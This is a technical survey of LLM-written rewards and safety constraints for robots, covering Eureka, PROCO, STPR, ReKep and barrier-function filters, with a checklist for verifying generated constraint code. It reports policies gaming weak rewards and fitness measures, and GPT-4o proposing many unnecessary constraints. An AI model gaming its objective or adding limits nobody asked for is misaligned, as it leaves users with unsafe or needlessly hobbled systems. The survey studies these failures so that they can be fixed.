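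$$p(\omega) = \begin{cases} e^{-10(\omega - 5)} & \text{if } \omega > 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\omega$ is how fast the object rotates. Just above a speed of 5, the penalty is almost 1. At 5.5 it is 0.007, and at 6 it is 0.00005. The code punishes a narrow band of speeds and lets the policy escape by spinning faster.

With this reward, the fitness score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. The fitness function counts how many targets in a row the hand reaches and ignores speed, so the search did not reject the code. Whether the policy spun faster is unknown, and part of the increase may be luck because each candidate gets only one training run. The error is easy to miss when reading the code because the variable is named `angular_velocity_penalty` and GPT-4's explanation describes a penalty for high speeds. Plotting the penalty against speed would reveal it.

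### What the fitness function leaves out

Selection can catch a bad reward only if the fitness function distinguishes good behavior from bad, and several fitness functions in these benchmarks are crude. In one task, two hands should pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but a trial counts as a success once the spout is within 5 cm of the bucket, even if no water leaves the kettle. By this measure, 11% of trials succeeded with the human-written reward and 91% with GPT-4's revision of it. In another task, the hands should open a bottle without letting the cap fall, but the measure checks only whether a distance exceeds 3 cm.

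The cabinet task is close to the drawer and vase example, and Ma and colleagues print a reward that GPT-4 wrote for it:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + 20\,d} + e^{-20\,(l + r)} + e^{20\,x}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the gripper to the handle, $l$ and $r$ are the distances from its two fingers to the handle, and $x$ is how far the drawer is open, in metres. This reward scored almost 12 on the scale where the human reward scores 1. It has no term for speed, force or contact with anything else.

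Suppose a builder adds a penalty of 1 for every time step in which the arm touches the vase. That penalty is comparable to the first two terms of the reward, which can never exceed 1 each, but it is tiny next to the third term, which is worth $e^{7.8} \approx 2{,}441$ per step when the drawer is open by 39 cm. If shoving the vase aside opens the drawer one step sooner, the policy gains about 2,400 points and loses one point for each step of contact.

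A penalty with a sensible weight can still disappear during the search. Suppose eight of the 16 candidates penalise touching the vase, and the detour around it slightly lowers the policy's success rate. The best policy trained with the penalty opens the drawer in 80% of trials, and the best one trained without it in 85% (these numbers are also invented). Eureka keeps the 85% version, so the code that GPT-4 rewrites in the next round has no vase penalty. If the task description mentions the vase, GPT-4 may add the penalty again, but Eureka will compare the new candidates in the same way.

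The text summary can also lead GPT-4 to remove the penalty term. If the policy has learned never to touch the vase, the summary shows a penalty of 0.00 at every point, just as it would if the penalty had no effect. The prompt lists discarding as an option for components that hardly change, and GPT-4 discarded the humanoid's `track_reward` on that basis.

A fitness function can miss qualities that people value in a robot's motion. In an experiment with human feedback, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write one reward per round for the running humanoid and replaced the automatic summary with a person's comments in everyday language. They then showed 20 students videos of the resulting humanoid and the one trained with the best automatic reward, in random order. A large majority preferred the version with human feedback, which ran more stably but a bit more slowly. The automatic search would have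 ranked that version lower, because the fitness function for this task measures only forward progress.

The direct fix is to include the vase in the fitness function, for instance by counting a trial as a success only if the drawer is open and the vase has not moved. Candidates that don't protect the vase then score lower. This works only if the simulator contains a vase and someone thinks of it before training starts.

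### Asking for safety terms in the prompt

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for the robot's own motors. A policy can often raise its score in simulation by driving the motors too hard, so the search favours rewards that leave out a penalty on torque. A person could add such terms to the finished reward, but would have to define them by hand, and a term that is too large can make the robot too cautious to complete the task. DrEureka instead adds a safety instruction to the task description, prompting the language model to consider terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable features of the particular task. The model chooses the weights.

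The instruction changes which rewards the model proposes, but the search still selects the winner of every round using the fitness function. If all 16 candidates penalise torque, the winner will too, but it may well be the one with the weakest penalty.

DrEureka also prepares the policy for differences between the simulator and the real world. It varies one physical parameter at a time, such as friction, and records the range in which the trained policy still succeeds. The language model then writes several proposals for a second round of training, each specifying which parameters to vary at random and how widely. Each proposal yields a policy. Because these policies train under different conditions, their simulated scores are hard to compare, so Ma and colleagues test all of them on the real robot.

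On a four-legged Unitree Go1, the policies were 34% faster and walked 20% farther than those from a human-designed reward and training setup. With a robot hand, the best policy made almost four times as many cube rotations in a fixed time as the human-designed one. The Go1 also learned to balance on a yoga ball and stayed up for minutes, indoors and outdoors. These results are important because the original Eureka tests took place only in simulation. The speed, distance and rotation results show that rewards with safety terms can work on hardware, but measuring how much those terms reduced strain on the motors would require data on torque or wear.

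### Letting the model write the fitness function too

Eureka needs a person to write the fitness function. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) try to remove this step in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives only a plain-language description of the robot and its objective. It writes candidate rewards, trains policies on them, then devises its own metrics to rank the recorded behavior. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to or better than Eureka's, and found that cheap models can find rewards as good as those from larger models. The typical candidate fails, though, so the system needs several runs to find a good one.

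Model-written metrics could improve safety or harm it. If the description mentions the vase, the model may include it in the metric, which would improve on a benchmark that only checks whether the drawer is open by 39 cm. But a model that omits the vase from the reward may also omit it from the metric, leaving no trusted measure to reveal the omission. Builders who use such a system should at least read the metrics before the search starts, which takes far less time than reading hundreds of rewards.

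### A penalty in the reward or a separate cost

The builder can also leave the vase out of the reward and use constrained reinforcement learning, which treats contact with the vase as a separate cost with its own limit.

With the cost separate from the reward, GPT-4 can raise the drawer term's maximum from 1 to 2,441 without changing the meaning of a budget of one knock in ten runs. A penalty inside the reward would need a new weight after each such rewrite. The search also can't remove the vase term, because it is in the cost function, which GPT-4 doesn't rewrite. The fitness function remains a weak point because it still ranks highest the reward whose policy opens the drawer most often, but every policy in the comparison has now trained under the same budget. The drawbacks are that training is less stable and the limit holds only on average.

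A separate cost function is also much easier to check than a penalty inside the reward. If it returns 0 for safe states and 1 for unsafe ones, a builder can compare its outputs with labelled examples in seconds. The right size for a penalty depends on everything else in the reward, so the builder has to train a policy to find out whether it works.

### Generating a cost when no recording shows an accident

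Xue and colleagues use such checks in PROCO, a method that learns from recorded data instead of trial and error. PROCO addresses a common problem with such recordings, which contain few or no accidents because a human operator stops the robot when a collision is near. For example, a recording might end with the arm moving fast, 3 cm from the vase. The last state counts as safe because the arm hasn't touched anything, but without the operator, the arm could not have stopped in time. If the training data contains no collisions, the algorithm rates this state as good as any other.

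To find such states, Xue and colleagues define a function $h(s)$ that is positive if state $s$ violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. They then estimate

$$V(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t} h(s_t)$$

which is the worst violation on the path from $s$ under the policy $\pi$ that avoids violations best. If $V(s)$ is positive, no policy can prevent a violation. The estimate requires examples of violations, and the recordings have none, so a language model has to write down what a violation looks like.

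The model writes a Python function, `get_cost(observation)`, which returns 0 if the observation is safe and 1 if not. The prompt asks for a "more conservative" function that also marks near misses as unsafe. To pass the tests on data, the function must flag all 100 unsafe examples that Xue and colleagues set aside for testing, and between 10% and 30% of the safe recordings. If the function fails, the model receives feedback and tries again, up to ten times.

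One example is a wheeled robot that has to stay at least 30 cm from hazards and avoid touching pillars. OpenAI's o4-mini first set the limits at exactly 30 cm for hazards and 45 cm for pillars, which flagged 2% of the safe data. After feedback, it chose 60 cm and 75 cm, which flagged 40%. Its third version used 45 cm and 60 cm.

The final margin of 45 cm therefore depends as much on the recordings as on the instruction. If the operators had always kept a metre away from hazards, a 45 cm margin would have flagged almost nothing, and the quota would have led to a wider one. If they had worked close to the hazards, the margin would have been narrower. A builder who wants a particular clearance around a vase should check the number in the final code.

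The unsafe examples can also expose errors that nobody could find by comparing the code with the instruction. A simulated walking robot had a speed limit of 2.34, and o4-mini wrote code that flagged any speed within 5% of the limit. This caught only 98 of the 100 violations, because the robot had exceeded the limit during a time step and the observation gives the speed at the end of the step. A margin of 10% caught 99, and the model then widened it to 15%.

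Once it has the cost function, the system learns a model of the robot's dynamics from the recordings. Starting from recorded states, it simulates one step with slightly random actions and keeps the results that `get_cost` flags, which stand in for the accidents missing from the recordings. Simulating five steps instead of one raised the average cost from 0.60 to 4.41, mainly on the navigation tasks, where the dynamics model is less accurate.

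This is also why the cost function should be stricter than the constraint. Suppose a vehicle is 50 cm from a hazard and approaches by 10 cm per step. It takes two steps to reach the constraint's limit of 30 cm but only one to cross a cost limit of 45 cm, so the danger shows up in a one-step simulation only with the stricter limit.

### What the generated cost achieved

Xue and colleagues added their method to three existing training algorithms, FISOR, CAPS and LSPC, and tested them on 17 simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In 12 , a simple robot drives to targets, presses buttons or pushes boxes while avoiding hazards, and in the other five, a robot has to move forward within a speed limit. None of the tasks involves a robot arm. Each cell gives the result for the algorithm alone, then the result with the generated cost.

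| Algorithm | Safe tasks (of 17) | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 / 15 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 10.70 / 0.60 |
| CAPS | 1 / 12 | 0.38 / 0.11 | 4.96 / 0.69 |
| LSPC | 2 / 8 | 0.38 / 0.19 | 6.99 / 1.44 |

A task counts as safe if the average cost is at most 1 after scaling by 10, which seems to allow about ten unsafe steps per run. This threshold is looser than the zero budget in the problem definition.

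Safety improves greatly, but reward falls by half to almost three quarters. Reward is scaled so that 0 is the worst return in the recordings and 1 is the best. In one button task, FISOR with the generated cost counted as safe with a reward of −0.03, below the worst recorded run. A policy that hardly attempts the task can pass this kind of safety test, so the safety and reward columns are best read together.

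The algorithms alone were also weak baselines in this test, because they normally learn from many unsafe examples and here had none. FISOR improved as Xue and colleagues put unsafe recordings back into the data. With all of them included, adding the generated cost traded reward for safety. The method is most useful when the data lacks unsafe examples, which is likely for an arm that works near breakable things.

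Xue and colleagues also prove that their method can't make a recorded state look safer than before, unless the state still counts as unsafe. This guarantee covers only the estimates of danger, so the trained policies could still get worse. On the walking task, LSPC's cost rose from 0.00 to 2.08 with the generated cost, and CAPS's rose from 0.39 to 2.83.

When Xue and colleagues removed parts of the method, using FISOR, the wording of the prompt mattered as much as the other components. The average cost rose from 0.60 to 1.51 without the instruction to be more conservative, to 1.45 without the tests on data, and to 1.27 without the simulated accidents. It rose to 0.90 when the maximum number of attempts was cut from ten to five, and to only 0.68 without the line telling the model it was an expert programmer.

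Gemini 2.5 Pro matched o4-mini with a cost of 0.61, while DeepSeek R1 reached 0.97. All three models date from 2025, and a newer one may need fewer attempts. The whole procedure needs little computation compared with Eureka's search, because the system can reject a bad cost function by testing it on data, without training a policy on it. Ten attempts at the cost function took at most 12 minutes on one of the tasks, and training took less than three hours on a single graphics card.

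The method works only if the robot's observations include the information the constraint depends on. Xue and colleagues restrict it to observations made up of numbers with known meanings, because having a vision-language model judge every recorded image would be too expensive. For the drawer task, those numbers would have to include the vase's position. If they include only the joint angles and how far the drawer is open, the model can't write a cost for the vase, however carefully the prompt describes the vase.

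## Turning generated conditions into hard limits

Training with a generated cost makes collisions with the vase rarer but doesn't rule them out. A hard limit needs fixed software that checks every planned position or command against the generated condition and rejects any that violate it. The systems that attempt this differ mainly in how much the language model may write, from a whole program to the name of a single object.

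### Free code that marks forbidden points

STPR, Seffo and colleagues' system, lets the model write any test for forbidden points. The prompt specifies only the name of the Python function, its inputs (the three coordinates of a point) and its output (true if the point is forbidden).

The system uses this function to convert the forbidden region into obstacle points before the search, so the planner never calls the function. The system asks the model for a second function, which returns a box big enough to contain the region, then draws random points inside the box and keeps 1,000 for which the first function returns true. Walls and furniture also get 1,000 points each. During the search, the planner finds the nearest point to each candidate position and discards the position if that point lies within the robot's radius. A\* and RRT\* therefore treat a forbidden region, such as a security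 camera's field of view, the same way as a physical obstacle.

The box needs to be checked as carefully as the test. If the forbidden region extends 60 cm from a hazard but the model's box extends only 40 cm, the outer 20 cm contain no points, so the planner treats that space as free even though the test is correct.

Seffo and colleagues tested STPR on navigation rather than manipulation, with a simulated TurtleBot driving through a house. They used Llama-3.1-70B to write the code and ran each of four scenarios ten times.

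| Scenario | Correct result | Time per plan, A\* / RRT\* | Path length, A\* / RRT\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a security camera's view | No path | 14.2 s / 14.6 s | none |
| Avoid a hidden hole | Detour | 12.5 s / 12.0 s | 10.0 m / 12.4 m |
| Stay out of the kitchen while an animal is there | No path | 12.9 s / 13.6 s | none |
| Keep a safe distance from a fireplace | Detour | 18.0 s / 17.3 s | 20.5 m / 25.8 m |

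Both planners gave the correct result in all ten runs of every scenario. Without the generated code, they broke the constraint every time. The language model accounted for most of the 12 to 18 seconds per plan, while sampling and search together took less than two seconds.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Seffo and colleagues noticed that a given model worked either every time or never, so ten runs of each of the four instructions provide little more evidence than one run of each.

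Of the other models tested, Llama-3.1-1B failed in all four scenarios. Granite-34B-Code left out Python import statements but worked with an adjusted prompt. Larger models succeeded in every scenario, but OpenAI's o1-pro took two and a half to eight minutes to answer.

The planner checks the positions it visits but not the lines between them, so a long RRT\* step can jump across a narrow forbidden strip. Seffo and colleagues leave those stretches to a local planner, which steers the robot from one waypoint to the next without collisions. Sensors can't detect an imaginary obstacle, so a builder also has to add the sampled points to the local planner's map.

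An arm would need a different check. The TurtleBot is roughly a disc, but an arm has several links and may hold an object, all of which have to stay out of the forbidden region. A test that takes only x, y and z also can't express "keep the cup upright", because those coordinates don't include the cup's orientation.

### Numerical functions over points on objects

A function can describe an object's orientation if it receives several points on that object. *ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a successor to VoxPoser from largely the same group, uses a vision model to propose points on the objects in view. Software numbers each point on the camera image, and GPT-4o writes Python functions that calculate with these points. For example, a function can calculate how far a teapot is tilted from the line between its handle and its spout.

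Each function returns a number, and the condition holds if that number is zero or less. GPT-4o divides the task into stages and writes two kinds of conditions for each. Sub-goal constraints must hold at the end of the stage, such as the spout being above the cup. Path constraints must hold throughout, such as the pot staying upright on the way. In simplified form, the problem for one stage is

$$\min_{\text{motion}} \; \lambda(\text{motion}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(k_t) \le 0 \;\text{ for every path constraint } f \text{ and time } t$$

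where $k_t$ holds the positions of the points at time $t$ and $\lambda$ adds up minor costs such as path length and closeness to obstacles.

The constraints in this formula are hard, but the software treats them as soft. It multiplies the value of each function by a large weight and adds it to the objective, as Huang and colleagues explain in an appendix. When the constraints conflict, the solver returns a compromise instead of reporting that no solution exists.

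Suppose one function requires the gripper to reach the drawer handle and another requires it to stay 10 cm from the vase, but the handle is only 6 cm from the vase. At the handle, the gripper violates the second condition by 4 cm. If it stops 4 cm from the handle, on the side away from the vase, it violates the first by 4 cm. With equal weights and penalties proportional to the violation, these two positions and every position between them have the same total penalty. The minor cost terms then determine how close the gripper comes to the vase. STPR's planner would instead report that no path exists.

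Tang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *GeoManip*, present their conditions as soft costs from the start. GPT-4o again writes the functions, but these take the measured points of whole object parts, such as the rim of a cup. They return zero if the relation holds perfectly and a positive number otherwise. The solver minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f_i \;+\; \alpha\,\lVert \Delta t \rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\,\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert_1$$

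where $K$ is the number of functions, and the last two terms discourage the gripper from moving by a large distance $\Delta t$ or turning by large angles $\Delta\theta$.

An average of this kind also depends on units. One of the paper's examples adds the misalignment of two surfaces to an error in height, apparently in metres. An angular error of six degrees then counts about as much as a height error of 10 cm, although nobody chose that weighting. If the second term were the clearance from a vase, the solver could reduce it by several centimetres to straighten a box by a few degrees.

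ReKep checks the path constraints in every control cycle, about ten times a second, and if one fails, it returns to an earlier stage whose constraints hold. For example, if someone takes the cup out of the gripper, the robot grasps it again. Backtracking helps the robot finish the task, but it can't undo harm such as spilled tea.

Neither paper tests an instruction like "watch out for the vase". ReKep's prompt says that GPT-4o does not need to consider collision avoidance, which a fixed cost handles instead. That cost applies within 15 cm of an obstacle, but the path solver does not apply it within 5 cm of the start and the target. If the vase stands right beside the drawer handle, this exemption removes the protection as the robot reaches for the handle. To make ReKep follow such warnings, a builder has to change the prompt and probably the exemption.

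Generated constraints performed worse than human-written ones in the ReKep experiments. In 70 trials on seven real tasks, the robot succeeded in 44.3% with generated constraints and 68.6% with constraints that a person had annotated. When the experimenters moved objects during three of the tasks, the rates were 26.7% and 46.7%. For pouring tea, which requires an upright pot, the robot succeeded in three of ten trials with generated constraints and eight of ten with annotated ones. When objects were moved, it succeeded in two of ten and four of ten. GPT-4o's code is only partly responsible for the gap, because the vision model sometimes failed to propose a point that the task needed. The point tracker, which loses points when something blocks the camera's view, caused the largest share of failures overall.

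Tang and colleagues compared their system with ReKep on four simulated tasks. Their system succeeded in 12 of 20 trials and ReKep in 4. Both papers report whether the robot finished the task, but not how often it violated a condition along the way.

A builder can turn these compromises into refusals with little work. After the solver finishes, the software can evaluate every safety function along the planned path and stop the robot if any value exceeds a small tolerance. The drawer would then stay closed, and the user would learn which condition the path violated.

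### Relations from a fixed menu

Brunke and colleagues turn GPT-4o's choices from a fixed menu into short entries, and fixed software carries out every step after that. For a held cup of water and a laptop, the entries are "laptop, above", "laptop, caution" and "constrained rotation".

To turn "above" into a region, the software copies the laptop's measured points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth closed surface around both sets. The result is a tall column over the laptop. The surface is a superquadric, a type of shape that ranges from ellipsoids to rounded boxes. In the simplest case, an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, the barrier function is

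$$h = \left(\frac{x}{a_x}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{y}{a_y}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{z}{a_z}\right)^2 - 1$$

where $x$, $y$ and $z$ give the gripper's position relative to the centre and $a_x$, $a_y$ and $a_z$ are the half-widths. The value of $h$ is zero on the surface, positive outside and negative inside. At every time step, the safety filter solves

$$\min_{u} \; \lVert u - u_{\text{cmd}} \rVert^2 + L_{\text{rot}}(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$$

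where $u_{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded set of joint velocities, $u$ is the set that the robot carries out, $L_{\text{rot}}$ penalises rotation when the model has asked for that, and $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero at the surface and grows with distance from it. Similar conditions prevent collisions with the scene and with the arm itself.

To see what this does to the gripper's speed, let $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is a constant rate. The ellipsoid has a half-width of 0.2 m, and the gripper is 0.3 m from its centre, heading straight towards it. Then

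$$h = \left(\frac{0.3}{0.2}\right)^2 - 1 = 1.25, \qquad \dot h = -\frac{2 \times 0.3}{0.2^2}\,v = -15\,v$$

where $v$ is the approach speed. The condition becomes $15v \le 1.25\gamma$. A rate of 2 per second limits the approach to 0.167 m/s, and a rate of 0.5 limits it to 0.042 m/s. The limit tightens as the gripper gets closer. At 0.22 m from the centre, with a rate of 2, it is 0.038 m/s, and at the surface it is zero. Movement along the surface leaves $h$ unchanged, so this condition doesn't slow it.

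The word "caution" changes $\alpha$. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $h^2$ normally and $\tfrac{1}{4}h^2$ under caution, which cuts the permitted approach speed to a quarter at every distance. In the example above, the limit would be 0.104 m/s normally and 0.026 m/s under caution.

Conflicting conditions have a different effect here than in ReKep. If the conditions block the way to the target, the arm stops short of it. Stopping satisfies all the barrier conditions as long as the scene is static and the arm is outside every forbidden region, because a motionless arm leaves every $h$ unchanged.

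The arm has to start outside the forbidden regions. Suppose the cup stands on a shelf directly above the laptop. Once the gripper closes on the cup, the "above" region applies and the gripper is already inside it. If the code used $h^2$ unchanged for negative values, the condition would let the gripper move further in, because $h^2$ is positive on both sides of the surface. A builder should test this case and choose a function that changes sign with $h$, which forces the gripper out.

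Keeping the cup upright is only a soft cost in this system. Brunke and colleagues put it in the objective, as $L_{\text{rot}}$, so that the filter would less often have no solution. This term reduced the median rotation speed by 75%, but a strong enough command can still tilt the cup.

### How well the relations worked

In the main experiment, people steered a real Franka arm by remote control through three scenes with various objects in the gripper. Each method had five recorded trajectories for each of eight scene and object combinations. The table gives the average share of time steps that violated a constraint.

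| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% |
| Laptop and books | Nothing | 36.3% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Cup of water | 28.1% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% |
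| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.1% | 30.9% |

With the full filter, the share was 0% in every row, so the filter enforced the constraints it received. The experiment did not test whether those constraints were the right ones, because it counted violations only of the regions that GPT-4o and the fixed software had produced.

Brunke and colleagues tested GPT-4o's choices separately, on more than 50 constraints with known answers. When they asked for all of a scene's constraints at once, it found 78% of the correct ones, but only 29% of its proposals were correct. When they asked about each pair of object and relation in turn, it found 99%, and 60% of its proposals were correct. They adjusted the prompt until it did well on these examples, so the figures for new objects will probably be lower. The other 40% of proposals were overly cautious, and each unnecessary constraint reduces the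 space in which the arm can move. In a crowded kitchen, that can leave the arm unable to do its job.

The filter also worked with learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. In a user study, people moved a bottle 132 times an hour with the filter and 120 times without it, so the filter did not slow them down. Without it, they violated constraints 5% of the time.

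### Templates with numbers

The menu has no slot for a distance or a speed. *From Words to Safety* adds them for mobile robots. GPT-4o fills in a template with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. For vague instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs", the fixed software computes

$$l = \max(\text{distance to the object},\; \text{margin below the speed limits})$$

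and compares the result with the buffer. The robot can therefore satisfy the instruction by staying away from the stairs or by driving slowly near them.

The filter uses simulation instead of a barrier function. It tries 50 command sequences at a time over a short horizon and scores each by its least safe moment. If the planner's command leaves enough margin, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it follows the safest sequence found. This works with any kind of template, because the software doesn't need to compute $\dot h$. But the random samples can miss a safe sequence, and the filter simulates only a short horizon, so the paper claims no formal guarantee of lasting safety. The filter relies on the robot being able to brake within a few steps, which an arm carrying a full cup can't do without spilling.

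GPT-4o tried to translate each of 12 instructions into a constraint five times. It produced the correct constraint in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight, so it never produced a wrong one. In simulation, the robot obeyed every instruction about forbidden areas and clearances and 93% of those about speed. It also obeyed all the vague instructions, but reached the goal in only 60% of those runs. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the obedience figures are optimistic.

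### A library of written rules

*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores constraints as sentences. Its library for tabletop tasks contains 93 safety rules. A small trained network selects the rules that apply to a task and scene, and GPT-5.5 uses them to plan a sequence of steps, such as grasping an object and putting it somewhere. A second vision-language model, the inspector, checks the plan. If it rejects the plan, it corrects the list of rules and GPT-5.5 tries again. After three rejections, the robot asks a person for help.

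Rule selection is the weak part. On 150 new combinations of task and scene, the network found 37% of the rules that applied and selected exactly the right set for four of them. The inspector has to catch what the network misses, and its best version judged 97.7% of 390 test cases correctly.

This check is a hard gate because no plan runs without passing it. However, the model judges the plan directly rather than by calculation, and it judges the list of steps, not the motion. Wu and colleagues say that their system does not replace collision avoidance or formal verification. But when scissors lay close to where the robot had to work with a roll of tape, the planner had the robot put them away first, whereas a safety filter could only have steered the arm around them.

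### Naming one obstacle

The model writes the least in AEGIS, a system that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add to existing vision-language-action models in *VLSA*. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to name the one obstacle most likely to get in the robot's way, such as "red milk carton".

An open-vocabulary detector then finds the carton in the image, and two depth cameras supply its 3D points. The software removes the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster, and computes the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper. The barrier function $h$ is the distance between the two ellipsoids, and a filter like the one above makes the smallest change to the commanded action that satisfies $\dot h \ge -10h$. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

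A rate of 10 per second is permissive. Since $h$ is a distance here, the gripper may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 10 cm away. In the simulation, a command of 1 moves the gripper at 0.2 m/s. If commands can't exceed 1 in any direction, the filter would slow a gripper moving straight at the obstacle along one axis only in the last 2 cm. That is enough for a milk carton that the robot only has to avoid hitting, but it leaves little margin for a vase on an unsteady shelf. The model also can't specify a larger clearance or a second obstacle.

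Correcting the action can also cause the robot to fail later in the task. Hu and colleagues report that the robot sometimes avoids the obstacle but then fails because the detour took it to positions that are rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones. The vision-language-action model may behave erratically there and not recover.

### What a guarantee covers

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and if one ellipsoid fully encloses the obstacle and the other fully encloses the gripper. Their clean-up step can break the second condition. If the discarded fifth of the points includes the neck of a vase, the ellipsoid may end below the neck, and the filter will let the gripper hit it. The robot still collided in a fifth to a third of the simulated episodes, which Hu and colleagues attribute mainly to perception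 errors of this kind. The filter constrains only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can also hit things.

The other guarantees have similar conditions. The filter built by Brunke and colleagues assumes that the joints follow the commanded velocities and that nothing in the scene moves unless the robot moves it. For STPR, Seffo and colleagues point out that A\* finds the shortest path on its grid and that if it finds no path, none exists. This holds only for the grid and the sampled points, so a robot might still fit through a gap that the grid is too coarse to show, and a path might cross a forbidden area that the points don't fill.

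These proofs start from a region that the code has already defined, so they can't show that the region matches the instruction. In STPR's kitchen scenario, the instruction was to stay out of the kitchen while an animal was there. The generated code blocked an area around the entrance, which was enough in the test because the robot started outside. In a kitchen with a second door, the robot could follow the code and still enter while the animal was there.

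The same can happen when the model chooses from a menu. Suppose the user says "keep the water away from the laptop" and the model chooses "above" but not "around". The filter then keeps the cup of water out of the space directly above the laptop, but the ordinary collision check lets it pass a few centimetres from the keyboard, and the logs would show no violations.

### Free code or templates

None of these papers tests free code and templates on the same instructions, so a builder has to compare them by the kinds of errors they allow. Free code can describe regions that nobody planned for. In STPR's camera scenario, the model calculated the distance and angle from the camera to each point and compared them with the camera's range and field of view. Brunke and colleagues' twelve relations can't express that region. But free code can contain a wrong sign, a wrong unit or a missing import,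 and the planner will enforce whatever the code returns.

Templates make most of these errors easier to find. A person can test the code for "above" once, on many objects, and reuse it. The remaining errors are a wrong object, relation or number, which a user can spot in a line such as "laptop, above, caution" without reading Python. The parser in *From Words to Safety* can also return a question when an instruction is unclear, whereas STPR's prompt requires the model to return a function every time. A builder who uses free-form code could add a way for the model to decline.

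For most household warnings, a template with fields for the object, relation, distance and speed is the better starting point. Free code can handle the instructions that don't fit the template, after a person has read the code. This code can also work with the same safety filter. The filter can't calculate $\dot h$ directly from a true-or-false test, which has no slope, but the software can sample the forbidden points, as STPR does, and enclose them in an ellipsoid, as AEGIS does. The ellipsoid will also block some free space, especially if the forbidden region is L-shaped. Splitting the region into several ellipsoids reduces that loss.

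## Checking generated constraint code before the robot moves

A planner enforces a generated function whether or not it is correct. For STPR, Seffo and colleagues had no automatic way to check that a function matched its instruction, and relied on people to judge it. Many mistakes in such code are easy to find, though, and a builder can look for them in a fixed order, starting with the checks that take seconds.

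| Step | Check | Errors it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the function by itself, with a time limit and no connection to the robot | Crashes, missing imports, endless loops |
| 2 | Check its inputs and outputs, units and coordinate frame | Wrong return type, centimetres used as metres |
| 3 | Test points that a person has labelled safe or unsafe | Wrong formula, wrong radius |
| 4 | Move and rotate the objects | Fixed coordinates, ignored or mishandled angles |
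| 5 | Plot the region and its sampled points over the scene | Wrong place, shape or height, gaps between points |
| 6 | Compare versions written by different models | Instructions with more than one reading |
| 7 | Simulate the task, including awkward starting positions | Paths that cut through the region, ways around the rule |
| 8 | Have a person read the code beside the instruction | Unused numbers, missing conditions |
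| 9 | Monitor the robot while it runs | Objects that have moved, events in the wrong order |

### Running the function by itself

The software that calls the function should treat a point as forbidden if the function crashes or the depth reading is missing. If it treats an error as "not forbidden", a bug that appears only in one corner of the room lets the robot enter that corner. A missing depth reading can have the same effect without a crash. Python code usually stores it as "not a number", and a test such as `distance < 0.5` is false for that value, so the point counts as free.

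Code that runs can still be wrong. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this happens in robot programs for 80 tasks, sorted by the first check they failed. Two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model for code, wrote the programs.

| Model | Python error | Impossible in the simulator | Ran but did not do the task | Success |
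|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before extra training | 77 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5B, after extra training | 11 | 28 | 27 | 14 |
| 7B, no extra training | 5 | 19 | 26 | 30 |

The 7B model failed on 50 tasks. Running the Python would have exposed five of those failures, and the simulator exposed 19 more. The other 26 programs ran to the end and did the wrong thing. The extra training, which used feedback from a code checker and a simulator, raised the number of the small model's programs that ran in the simulator from 0 to 41, but only 14 of those did the task. These rates come from small models writing whole programs, so they don't apply to constraint functions written by a current model. A better model's programs will probably crash less often, leaving a larger share of its mistakes for the later steps to catch.

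### Return values, heights and units

The function that STPR's model wrote for the hidden hole returns both a true-or-false value and a list of bounding-box limits, as the prompt for that scenario asked. In Python, a pair of values counts as true whatever it contains, so a planner that runs `if is_in_constraints_Hole(x, y, z):` would treat every point in the house as forbidden.

The effect would be milder in STPR's sampling step. Every random point in the box would pass the test, so the forbidden region would become a square instead of a disc. Seffo and colleagues describe the region in their plot as rectangular, with an added safety radius, but the printed function defines a disc with the hole's exact radius of 50 cm. The pair of values would explain the rectangle, although the plot may only show the bounding box.

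The same function forbids only a layer half a millimetre thick, because the prompt gave the hole a height of 0.0005 m. This does no harm in STPR, whose A\* planner works on a flat floor plan. But if a planner checked a gripper position 2 cm above the hole, the function would mark it as free. A builder can catch this by testing one point above the hole at the height where the robot moves.

To check units and coordinate frames, the builder can pass the function the object's centre exactly as the robot's perception software reports it. If the function returns false, it and the robot probably use different units or a different origin.

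### Five readings of one fireplace

STPR's fireplace prompt gives a heat intensity of 1000, a dissipation factor of 0.5, a safe intensity of 50 and a safe distance of 0.5. It asks for a "hemispherical heat radiation model", which settles the shape of the region but not how the heat falls with distance $d$. If it falls exponentially, the edge of the forbidden region lies where

$$1000\,e^{-0.5\,d} = 50, \qquad d = \frac{\ln 20}{0.5} \approx 6.0 \text{ m}$$

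A plain inverse-square law puts it where

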